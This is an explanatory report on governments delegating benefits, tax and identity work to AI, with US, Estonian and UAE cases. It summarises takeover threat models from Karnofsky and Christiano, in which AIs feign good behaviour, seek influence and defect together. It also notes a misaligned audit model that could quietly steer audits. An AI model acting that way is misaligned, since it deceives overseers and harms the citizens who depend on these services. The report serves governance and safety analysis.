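# AI in government administration, benefits, tax and identity systems as a source of leverage for misaligned AI

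## What would it mean for an AI system to have leverage through government administration?

Government administration is the office work through which a state acts, such as paying benefits, assessing tax, keeping registers of people, land and companies, buying goods and writing to citizens. Governments have begun to hand parts of this work to AI systems, including AI agents, which plan steps and operate other software to complete a task. Whoever does the work has some leverage, meaning the ability to change what people and institutions do, or can do, by controlling a function they depend on. Officials have that leverage today and mostly use it for the purposes set out in law, but AI safety researchers worry that some AI systems might not.

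### One payment, from application to bank account

Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes in the United Kingdom to pay their rent, is a good example of how much of a state's work consists of records and messages. According to *Housing Benefit*, the British government's guide for claimants, a tenant applies to the local council, or applies as part of a claim for Pension Credit, a top-up for older people. In that case the Pension Service sends the details on to the council. (Universal Credit is replacing Housing Benefit, and most new claimants now have to apply for that instead.)

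A Housing Benefit claim relies on government records from the start. Claimants must give a national insurance number for themselves and any partner, or evidence that lets officials trace one, according to the housing charity Shelter. In *After you have made a claim for Housing Benefit*, Luton Council promises an assessment within four weeks, but warns of delays while it waits for data from the Department for Work and Pensions or the tax authority.

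An officer then works out an entitlement from the tenant's income, rent and household, and applies a cap on total benefits. According to the 2024 copy of *Housing Benefit*, the cap covers most people below State Pension age. The tenant receives the decision by letter. In Wandsworth, in London, the letter contains every figure used in the calculation, and according to Wandsworth Council's *Housing Benefit claim decision*, the tenant has one month to dispute the decision.

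A payment order then moves the money. Private tenants usually receive it in their bank accounts, while council tenants get a lower rent bill, according to Citizens Advice's *How to claim Housing Benefit*. Central government, through the Department for Work and Pensions, pays councils a subsidy for the benefit they award.

Each step involves reading, calculating, writing or sending a message, and AI agents can do all of those. If an AI system did the whole job, the tenant would depend on it for the rent.

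### The argument from numbers

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Researchers disagree about how often current models show signs of such aims. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, set that dispute aside in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He asked whether AI systems with human-like skills could overthrow humanity if, for whatever reason, they tried to do so together.

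Karnofsky argued that AIs no smarter than people would be dangerous enough, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a developer that has just finished training can use the same machines to run a huge number of copies. Older versions of the worry about misaligned AI relied on a superintelligence that could invent new weapons or outwit any human opponent.

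Karnofsky estimated how many copies of an AI system its developer could run with the computing power used to train it. He adapted his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts how much computing power advanced AI will need. If training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second, the same computing power could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. The developer could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky compared this with the world's working-age population of about five billion, and with the United States armed forces, which the copies would outnumber more than a hundred to one.

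These were illustrative numbers for a system arriving around 2036, and the answer is only as good as the two inputs. If each copy cost ten times as much to run, the same machines would support about 30 million. (Karnofsky notes that the report's central estimates for both inputs would have given a larger number than his.)

Since then, hardware has started to catch up with that illustration. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI alone could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" (with a range of 400,000 to around 300 million), but only on tasks that AI could already do. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) considers all the AI chips that manufacturers are likely to produce from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the paper's range as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most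 capable models. Because agents work nights and weekends, Li and Bye equate this with the weekly hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model.

The capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that it grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6 times over the same period.

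The comparison with Karnofsky's scenario is loose because he imagined copies of one system under one developer, each able to do more or less any intellectual task a person could do from a computer. Epoch's figures cover every company's chips and don't estimate demand for agents, and Li and Bye themselves raise the possibility of a glut. Still, a population of tens or hundreds of millions of AI agents, which was a thought experiment in 2022, now depends on chip production schedules.

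Karnofsky expects such a population to gain power mostly through the actions of humans, because putting AI systems into more and more jobs is profitable. In his scenario the AIs are hostile from the start but are "mostly behaving themselves", so people make more copies of them and give them more responsible roles. A few get caught stealing or lying, but people keep using AI. He compares the AIs to would-be rebels before a revolution, who avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance of winning together.

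One common objection is that humans could switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs but expects a large population of them to find some way to protect itself, for example through human allies who hold property on its behalf. Another common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so each will keep the others in check. He replies that this works only while the AIs side with their owners. If they side with one another, the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs against humans.

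Both replies depend on coordination between AIs, which Karnofsky assumes at the outset and does not try to establish in the post. He shows only that if many AIs shared an aim and acted on it together, their numbers and positions could be enough, even without superhuman intelligence.

### When automated systems fail together

In *What failure looks like*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes how training could produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training searches through a vast number of possible systems and keeps those that perform well. A system that seeks influence will also perform well, because doing the job is a good way to gain influence. Developers who reward systems for seeming trustworthy may therefore end up favoring those that are best at seeming trustworthy, whether or not they are.

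Christiano is unsure how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he thinks it very plausible that it would do so by default. He also sees reason for hope, because training changes systems gradually and they might pick up roughly the right aims before they become sophisticated enough to fake them.

In his account, influence-seeking systems first provide useful services and sensible policy advice so that people consult them more. Some fail badly, and people fix those cases. As society relies more on automation, it reaches a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", meaning many automated systems failing at about the same time. Past that point, an influence-seeker has less reason to behave well, since it may do better after a collapse than under the existing rules.

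The trigger would probably be a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems malfunction and make the crisis worse, which exposes other systems to conditions they weren't trained for. Some of these failures involve no hostile aim. Christiano also doubts that society would get a useful warning, because people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one.

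A related idea is correlated defection, in which many AI systems turn against their users at about the same time because they share training, aims or a trigger. The systems would not necessarily need to exchange messages, since copies of one model are likely to respond to the same situation in similar ways.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned this part of the scenario in the comments under Christiano's post. He argued that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He also noted that the world may already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, yet nobody expects that to happen. Wei Dai replied with the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much of a common plan. He added that frightened humans might hand over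 more power during a catastrophe in the hope that AI could end it. Ngo thought that coordination against opposition looks difficult if each system has about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each has about as much as a country.

That makes the kind of position AI systems hold at least as important as how many of them there are.

### Why government offices matter here

Christiano mentions government directly but briefly. He writes that as bureaucracies, police forces and militaries automate, leaders may one day find that they still have formal authority but no longer control what these institutions do. Karnofsky's examples of growing roles for AI are company decision-making, cars, robots and military aircraft. Applying Karnofsky's argument to benefit offices and tax departments is an inference, but three features of public administration make it a natural one.

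The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario have to acquire property and accounts by stealth or through human allies. Officials openly give a government's AI system credentials, connect it to the records and tell staff to use its output, because it could not do its job otherwise. Misuse of that access might look like ordinary work for a while.

Official decisions also have legal force. A tenant can ignore a stranger's letter saying that their rent support has stopped, but a council's decision to stop it takes effect. The law already allows machines to make some official decisions. In Britain, a computer can make many of the social security decisions that fall to the minister, provided that an officer is responsible for operating it. Other bodies then act on the result without deciding the question again.

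Finally, the whole population depends on this work. People can change banks or stop using a chatbot, but they cannot switch to another government to handle their taxes or pension. A failure across many offices would affect almost everyone, including people who have never chosen to use AI.

Harm could also come without any failure or revolt. Some researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. Others doubt that control of administrative work would give an AI much leverage against a government that still commands police and soldiers.

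### How far a government hands over the work

"The council uses AI for benefits" could describe any of four degrees of delegation. The system may only advise, for instance by flagging a claim whose stated wages differ from the tax authority's data. It may draft the calculation and the letter for an officer to finish. It may issue the award and the payment once an officer approves them, or it may issue them without approval.

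That last degree does not require sophisticated technology. A Social Security Scotland page archived in 2023 describes how a computer checks the criteria for two winter heating payments and automatically makes the award to anyone who meets them. It makes no award to anyone else, and caseworkers handle any manual applications. This software follows fixed rules and can grant money, but it leaves contested cases to people. Letting an AI system interpret evidence would be a larger step.

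An AI system has a delegated role if its output takes effect in practice, whether or not a person formally signs it. An officer who approves every draft without reading it has handed the decision to the system, even though the officer still officially makes it.

### Five tests, and one housing benefit clerk

Delegated roles vary widely in how much leverage they give an AI system, and five tests help to compare them. The tests are a working checklist and do not produce a score.

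- Reach: how many people, how much money and how many other offices does the role affect?
- Discretion: how much do the rules leave to the judgement of whoever does the job?
- Visibility of misuse: who would notice, and how soon?
- Reversibility: can someone undo the decision, and does undoing it repair the harm?
- Execution: will other people and institutions carry out the decision without checking it?

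A human clerk who approves Housing Benefit claims has modest reach, handling a share of the claims in one council area. That reach extends a little further in places such as Cheshire East, where a single form covers both Housing Benefit and help with council tax, according to Cheshire East Council's *Housing Benefit*.

The clerk also has little discretion over amounts, which follow from rules, but has more over timing and scrutiny. Cheshire East Council normally decides within ten working days of receiving all the information it needs, so whoever judges that something is missing can restart the wait. Claimants can ask for backdated payments, and someone has to judge those requests too. Shelter notes that a council that suspects an offence has wide powers to demand information from landlords, employers, banks and credit reference agencies. A clerk can trigger those demands by raising a suspicion.

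How visible an error is depends on its direction. A private tenant soon notices a missing payment and has a notice showing the figures. A council tenant never handles the money, so Citizens Advice recommends checking the rent account regularly. Tenants who receive too much have less reason to complain, so catching those errors depends more on official checks.

Most wrong decisions can be reversed. The tenant has a month to challenge one. A different person at the council then reviews it, as Shelter Scotland explains, and after that the tenant can appeal to a tribunal. The council can pay the benefit it owes, but it may not be able to give back a home that the tenant has lost in the meantime.

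The clerk has the most leverage when a decision is carried out, because the bank credits the account, the rent office lowers the bill and central government pays its subsidy, all without checking the tenant's payslips again.

A single clerk therefore has real power over a few households but almost none over the state. Much of the safety comes from clerks being separate people. One may be dishonest or careless, but colleagues, reviewers and clerks in other councils are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time.

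Suppose instead that many councils used the same AI model to approve claims without a person's agreement. The rules, the letters and the right of appeal could all stay the same, and the model would have no more discretion over any one claim. But its reach would grow from one caseload to a large part of the country's claimants. A flaw or a hostile aim in the model could affect all of them at once, as Christiano's scenario requires. Reversal would also become harder, because tribunals that now hear few appeals would receive a great many. If councils had also given the reviews to AI, the "different person" reviewing a decision might be another copy of the system that made it.

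## How much of the United States government's office work has gone to AI?

US federal agencies use AI mostly to advise officials and draft text. In the tax and benefits work that auditors and reporters have described, officials still make the final decision, and AI acts alone mainly when it answers questions from the public. But the Trump administration wants agencies to use much more AI, and it has cut many of the staff who used to do the work.

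Some government websites now call AI "super intelligence" (SI), though the name does not refer to a new kind of system. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, describes a September 2026 executive order directing agencies to write "SI" in place of "AI". The Social Security Administration now writes, in *Super intelligence at Social Security*, that it has used SI for more than 20 years.

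### What the White House expects of agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sent agencies two memos about AI. In the first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), OMB told agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks". Large agencies had 180 days to write a strategy for removing barriers to AI, and every agency needed a chief AI officer to promote AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes a fact sheet that describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

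The second memo, M-25-22, covers purchasing. OMB tells agencies to buy AI quickly and cost-effectively. It also bars the use of nonpublic government data to train outside AI systems without an agency's consent, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

OMB sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects things such as someone's civil rights, health or access to government services. Before using such AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the project reviews. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, keep suitable human oversight and collect feedback. It must also offer human review and appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply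 or stop using the system.

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for judging benefit applications, checking whether someone is still eligible, detecting fraud, setting penalties or controlling access to benefit accounts. These tasks would make up nearly all the work of an American counterpart of the housing benefit clerk.

However, the rules have several exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement after concluding in writing that it would increase risks or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Officials can decide that a use on the list does not meet the definition. OMB also does not count software that only follows human-written rules as AI, so the safeguards would not apply to a federal version of Scotland's automatic heating payments.

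OMB's testing rule lets an agency with no access to a model's code, data or inner workings test the model by sending it questions and looking at the answers. Agencies that buy commercial models will usually lack that access. Such tests can catch an unreliable system, but they would probably miss a misaligned one that behaves well until it has a reason not to.

### The official list of AI uses

Most agencies must list their AI uses every year. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 entries the year before (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026).

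*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a Brookings report, puts the increase in disclosed AI uses at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. Part of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and a spokeswoman attributed the jump to such changes, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

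The number of entries is also a poor measure of how much work agencies have handed over to AI. An entry can be anything from a tool for a handful of analysts to a phone bot used by millions of people. Brookings found that some agencies had listed ordinary statistical programming languages.

The Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, together account for less than 3% of the AI uses in the inventory. Social Security reported 17 uses that support service delivery and benefits processing, about half its total. The Treasury Department listed 129 uses, 61 of them at the IRS, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. At least 16 of the IRS uses involve its own IT.

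The use of AI in identity checks is harder to count because the checks are often part of a larger service. The IRS, for example, uses AI to help verify taxpayers who log in to their online accounts, and Government Executive found identity verification among the high-impact uses.

Agencies labelled 445 uses as high-impact, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department's examples include a tool that summarizes clinical data, a voice bot for its call center and a security tool that detects unusual behavior. Judging by its name, the security tool also enforces a response automatically, so it is one of the few that seem to act without approval, though it does not decide anyone's benefits.

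Offices interpret "principal basis" differently. At the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated any use that was not the principal basis for a decision as not high-impact, while Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact, according to Brookings. Across the government, agencies decided that 110 uses on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses were not high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

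Friedler's question is closer to the idea of a delegated role. OMB accepts that a use can be high-impact even when a person oversees it. But an agency whose officers approve whatever the AI recommends can still argue that the officers make the decisions.

Even where agencies accept that a use of AI is high-impact, they often don't show that they have followed the rules. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risks. The safeguards may still exist, but outsiders cannot check.

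### What the list leaves out

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report to the federal inventory of AI uses. Other agencies can leave out national security systems and most research, and can withhold sensitive uses from the public version. They report many everyday uses only in bulk. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 of these, including sorting incoming email, writing first drafts of documents, summarizing long reports and generating code. These may be where AI affects the most office work, but the inventory does not show how many reports are summarized or how many officials read the summaries.

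Brookings points out that the inventory also omits AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The inventory doesn't cover state governments either, although they run unemployment insurance and other benefits. Michigan's unemployment system, for instance, wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud in the 2010s.

The public would see fewer than half of the AI uses on the IRS's internal list. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active uses on that list in June 2025. The IRS had marked 65 of them as sensitive or as research that it did not have to report. GAO also found that the internal list was incomplete. It omitted several AI tools for building criminal cases, and a tool for spotting possible insider threats had taken more than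 two years to appear.

### The IRS: fewer staff, more AI

The IRS had about 100,000 employees at the start of 2025. DOGE then cut more than a quarter of them (Rogelberg 2026, *It's hard to know exactly what the objective of DOGE was*). FedScoop reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers an "AI boom" would help make up the difference. The agency has hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount is about the same as before, and its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, wants an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*).

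GAO found that 61% of the IRS's AI uses were still in development in June 2025. Of the 43 uses for tax compliance and fraud, 18 were running. In most of them, the AI gives a tax return or fraud report a risk score or recommends an audit, and an IRS official decides whether to pursue the case.

On the scale of delegation, this is advice, but it may still give the system considerable influence, since officials have little reason to open a return that the AI ranks as safe. Taxpayers whom the IRS does not audit rarely learn why and have no reason to complain. A misaligned system that steered audits away from certain companies would therefore be harder to notice than one that steered audits toward them.

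The IRS delegates more to its bots, which answer taxpayers without an official approving each response. GAO counted 11 voice bots and two chatbots, which handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from over five million a year earlier. The bots have little discretion, though, and a wrong answer does not by itself change anyone's tax bill.

The IRS is also developing AI to rewrite its software. GAO describes tools that read old computer code, explain how it works and draft a replacement in a modern language. One of them is for the Business Master File, a core tax system written in a 60-year-old language. With these tools, the IRS expects to need fewer staff who know such languages.

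This is only drafting, but it could matter more than the bots because a mistake or a deliberate change in this code could affect every business account the system handles. If the staff who understand the original code have left, few people could check the new version against it. The risk depends on how carefully the IRS reviews and tests the new code. GAO does not raise the possibility of misaligned AI here.

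The IRS had not yet put its AI agents into operation when the Treasury published its 2025 inventory. One would decide where to send scanned mail from taxpayers. Another would check the agency's cloud computing setup and make "bounded decisions", with a person accountable at every level. FOX 10 Phoenix's *IRS to roll out Salesforce AI agents following workforce reduction* reported that the IRS also planned to use commercial agents.

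#### Did the cuts help or hurt?

The staff cuts gave the IRS a reason to automate, but they also removed many of the people who could do it safely. The agency's main analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, according to GAO. The team that governs AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff. The chief technology officer paused or stopped supporting 10 of his team's 11 AI projects. Officials also warned that one model for choosing which returns to audit might never be used, because there might be nobody left to do the audits.

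A shortage of auditors could eventually make the IRS's AI worse too. The agency trains its models on the results of past audits, so fewer audits would give it less data to update them. IRS officials told GAO that this could weaken the agency's ability to collect revenue.

The agency's leaders describe the results very differently. In April 2026, Bisignano called the filing season the "most successful" in history and said staff cuts had done no harm (FedScoop). Democratic senators strongly disputed this. Bisignano also said "No staffing shortage here" and cited 120 million returns processed and 80 million refunds issued (Government Executive, 2026).

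The IRS reported these figures itself, and they measure volume, not how many returns it handled correctly or how much tax it failed to collect. They also don't show that AI did the work, since the agency had moved hundreds of IT and human resources workers into processing returns and customer service.

The inspector general for tax administration was more cautious. It found that the units managing the filing season had lost 17% to 19% of their staff, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Downsized IRS Faces Tough 2026 Filing Season, Watchdog Warns* (2025). It also found that the 2025 government shutdown and hiring freeze had delayed hiring and shortened training.

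There is little evidence about how much money the AI has saved. GAO reports that the two IRS units that use AI most estimated their AI costs at over $58 million in fiscal year 2024, excluding some staff and maintenance costs. More than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's AI inventory did not include the AI's expected benefit to the agency. The IRS also had no process for checking that its AI spending served its goals. The agency has saved on salaries, but those savings could disappear if fewer audits lead it to collect less tax.

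### Social Security: phone calls and disability claims

The Social Security Administration pays pensions and disability benefits to some 74 million people, according to KFF Health News. AARP, an organization for older Americans, reports that the agency's staff has fallen from about 57,000 to 51,400. Here too, phone service is the most automated part of the work.

Under Trump, the agency introduced a phone bot that its staff had tested under President Biden and judged not ready. One former employee called and responded to the bot by pressing keys, but got nowhere until it malfunctioned and put him through to a person. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under Biden, told KFF Health News that the new leadership's attitude was to "go fast and fix it later".

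The Social Security Administration reports much better service. In *SSA Commissioner Briefs Social Security Advisory Board on Major Customer Service Improvements*, it credits its new phone system with handling 30% of calls instantly and says callers now resolve 90% of calls through self-service or a callback.

The Social Security Administration's reported average time to answer the phone fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to seven in September. But Kathleen Romig, a Social Security policy expert, told AARP that the average largely reflects how long callers take to choose between self-service and a live agent. Callers who choose an agent may wait much longer. If nobody counts the callers who give up on the phone bot, an official who looks only at the average cannot tell whether the bot is solving problems or turning people away.

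Disability claims involve far more judgement, because the agency has to decide from medical records whether someone is too ill to work. One of its tools, Intelligent Medical-Language Analysis Generation, helps staff work through those records. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes federal funding to improve the tool and the system that processes the cases. The stated purpose is to support the staff who make the decisions, so this use of AI belongs at the advisory end of the scale.

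The tool's advice can still decide a case if staff rely on the tool to find the relevant evidence. If a claimant's key test result is on page 900 of a medical file, the outcome may depend on whether the tool finds it. State agencies make most of the first decisions on these claims for the federal government, so a flaw in the tool could affect decisions in many states at once.

The Social Security Administration reports that it processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal year 2025, up 10% from the year before, and has cut the average time for a first decision by almost 45 days since January 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. Bisignano, who also runs the agency, credited "smarter technology," better work with the states and a focus on efficiency. The figures do not separate the effect of AI from the other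 factors or show whether the faster decisions are correct.

A task force of the National Academy of Social Insurance, a nonprofit organization of experts, has urged the agency to put safeguards for AI in place first. The task force warned in *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits* against cutting staff on the assumption that "AI can fill in the gap".

### The same few models across the government

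The more agencies use the same AI model, the more of them a flaw in it could affect. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, makes it easier for agencies to use the same products. Under its OneGov strategy, agencies no longer have to negotiate separately for the same software, according to Brookings. A platform called USAi gives them a common place to try out AI models.

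Government Executive reports that agencies named Microsoft's Copilot in 102 entries in the 2025 inventory and Anthropic's Claude in 25. Those numbers understate how common the big companies' chatbots are, since agencies can report the most routine uses in bulk. OMB's deputy director for management, Eric Ueland, told a conference in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, to at least 10,000 employees. It is not clear how often those employees use the chatbots or for what.

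Agencies also rely on outside companies to build and run AI. According to Brookings, contractors were involved in 72% of the fully operational uses whose entries give such details. In M-25-21, OMB advises agencies to consider contract terms that prevent vendor lock-in. It also requires them in most cases to share custom-built code and models with one another, which saves money but can spread flaws between agencies.

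The administration has already ordered agencies across the government to end their contracts with Anthropic and stop using its software, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Only 25 listed uses involved Claude, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. Removing Copilot, or several vendors at once, would be much harder.

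In September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a public chatbot. GSA operates it, and it runs on Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Google's Gemini. It answers questions such as how to replace a Social Security card, according to Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*. Right after the launch, it contradicted Trump by answering that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, but it later began to decline some political questions.

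For now, America.gov only advises people. According to the site, users will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals there by early 2027. *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump has also signed an executive order requiring agencies to connect many of their services to the site. If the plan works, two companies' models could handle requests that people now make to dozens of separate agencies.

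## How far have Estonia, the United Arab Emirates, Albania and others gone?

Several smaller countries have announced bolder plans than the United States. The United Arab Emirates wants to move half of its government's work to AI agents by April 2028, Estonia intends to give AI agents official identities, and Albania has made an AI system a minister. But the systems these governments have launched so far mostly answer questions or help officials. None of these governments has said that its systems award contracts, set tax bills or stop benefits without human approval.

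### The case for an "agentic state"

Luukas Ilves, Estonia's former government chief information officer, and three co-authors made the case for AI agents in government in their 2025 paper *The Agentic State*. According to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), they argue that agents can work across separate databases and administrative systems. For instance, an agent with access to all the relevant records could fetch the missing data that delays some Housing Benefit claims.

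A group also named the Agentic State, with members from several governments and the World Bank, released a white paper at a summit in Tallinn in October 2025. According to Defense One's *Why Ukraine and Estonia are embracing government by AI* (2025), the group wants governments to use autonomous decision-making in many of their processes. Ilves told the reporter that people would get benefits and business licenses much faster, and could ask for them in any language or through an agent on their phone. He called public procurement, which he put at 10% of the world's GDP, a "broken process", and said "we can replace human buying with agentic buying".

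Estonia also has a practical reason to automate. It has 1.3 million people, and its working-age population is shrinking. To keep the same number of clerks, the state would have to hire from a smaller pool, in competition with private employers. Labor productivity has also fallen relative to the EU average, from about 89% in 2021 to 79% in 2025, according to *Next Phase of Estonia's Digital Transformation* by the OECD economist Zuzana Smidova. She cites research suggesting that AI could add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth, though that estimate is not specific to Estonia or to government.

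Ilves said governments could not yet let AI run a whole area such as social policy, as opposed to processing benefit claims. If AI only processed claims, people would still choose the rules, but the AI would have a good deal of leverage over claimants.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* takes a more cautious view, warning that agents without suitable safeguards could shift discretion away from officials and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The agents' reliability in government work is also a concern. New York City, for instance, launched a chatbot to guide business owners through local rules without testing it enough on them.

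### Estonia: identities for agents

Estonia's public institutions have carried out more than 130 AI projects, including automatic transcription in courts and environmental monitoring, according to Smidova. The one citizens are most likely to come across is Bürokratt, a network of chatbots on government websites. It answers questions, tells people which authority they need and explains procedures step by step. If it can't help, it transfers the person to a customer service representative, according to its developer, the state's Information System Authority (RIA).

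Bürokratt only advises, but Estonia wants it to become a single interface for most government services, much as the White House wants for America.gov. That would greatly increase its reach even if it never decided a case, because people would depend on it to find out what they can claim.

In January 2026 Estonia started eesti.ai, a national programme to make its people's work more valuable by using AI. In June the programme's advisory board agreed to create "AI ID codes" for agents, according to Global Government Forum's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (2026). The plan made headlines abroad. Prime Minister Kristen Michal said that people must be able to tell whom an agent represents, what it may do and who answers for its actions.

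*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that Estonia's plan for AI builds on the way Estonians already act for one another. The plan is more modest than giving AI legal rights, which some news coverage suggested Estonia was about to do. Every resident has an 11-digit personal code, which state registers, banks and pharmacies use to label their records. The code is not secret, and nobody can log in with it alone. When an accountant files a company's taxes, she logs in as herself, and the system records what the company has allowed her to do and when that permission ends.

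AI agents don't have a place in this system yet. If someone asks an agent to file their tax return, the tax authority's computers identify only the person. That is already a practical problem, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer agents within their popular chatbots (Desmarais, 2026, *Estonia creates AI ‘ID Codes’ to govern autonomous agents*). The Estonian government wants to avoid people having to give an AI assistant access to all their services and data.

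Under the design Ilves describes, a person could request a second code, probably starting with 9, in a separate register. The code would belong to the person rather than to a particular agent, since one person might use dozens of agents in a day. The person would attach limited permissions to the code, and agents would not become legal persons. Ilves was giving his own views, and officials were still discussing the design.

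#### Permission to read, permission to act, and a signature

A second Estonian project concerns the government's side of the exchange. If an agent turns up with a request, how does an office check what it may do? RIA is working on this in a project named Aruait, or Reason Reserve in English, which runs from May 2026 to April 2028 on a budget of 1 million euros. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* distinguishes between three things an office has to settle:

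- Access: what information may the agent retrieve, for whom and for what purpose?
- Action: which applications or changes may it submit?
- Approval: when must a person review, confirm or digitally sign?

Suppose a homeowner wants an agent to help with a building permit. Giving it access to her property records would let it advise her or draft the application, but it would need separate permission to submit the application. Even if she gave that permission, the law might still require her signature. RIA also wants every permission to be narrow, traceable to a responsible person or organization, and easy to withdraw.

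These rules would limit the damage a misaligned agent could do, since access to records would not let it change them. They would help less against an agent that misused the permissions it had, for example by leaving a fact out of an application. The homeowner would catch the omission only if she read the application carefully before signing it.

Aruait's agents would also act for the applicant, but the office would still decide. An agent would therefore have much less leverage than a benefits clerk, unless a large share of the population relied on the same agent. RIA warns that without an Estonian system of rules and checks, public services could come to rely on foreign companies' products.

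So far the project is mostly preparation. RIA plans to test one complete service process, and as of October 2026 it had not set a date for consulting suppliers. The design also depends on Estonia's identity system, whose cards had a serious security flaw in 2017.

### The United Arab Emirates: half of government in two years

The UAE has set the most ambitious target. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as saying this meant "autonomous execution and decision-making". He added that AI could already run a series of actions "without human intervention".

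He also said the government would judge ministers and heads of agencies partly on how fast they adopt the new approach. This gives them a strong reason to hand over work quickly, and perhaps a reason to relabel existing software as an agent, particularly since the announcements do not explain how the half will be measured. Officials and reporters have variously described it as half of "sectors", "operations", "services", "processes" and "tasks".

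The first four agents arrived in May, at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and senior officials where Ilves also spoke. They cover procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes their jobs in much more cautious language than the April announcement:

- The procurement agent supports purchasing teams and speeds up their work.
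- The tax agent helps to verify data and review tax cases.
- The customer service agent finds information for the staff who answer the public.
- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technical teams to fix problems.

On the scale of delegation, the first three advise or assist. The tax agent resembles the IRS models that help officials choose audits, and could influence the outcome in the same way if officials rarely look beyond what it shows them. Technical support is harder to place, because "manages" could mean anything from sorting requests to changing settings on its own. It could also have the widest reach of the four, since every other service depends on working computers.

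Progress since then has been mostly organizational. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop in August to start the strategy part of the programme. The official message there was "Human leads, AI enables", which is quite different from autonomous decision-making. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) reports that in October the emirate of Dubai, which has its own government, launched a separate programme to assess hundreds of possible uses in 33 public bodies.

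The UAE's federal cabinet approved a full strategy only in late November, about seven months into the two years. According to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026), the government aims to train 80,000 federal employees in AI, at least halve the time government operations take, and keep at least 90% of its AI agents on secure government infrastructure. It also approved FedAI, a platform through which public bodies will share AI tools, and named 17 partners for it. Nine technology companies will help with the training, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026).

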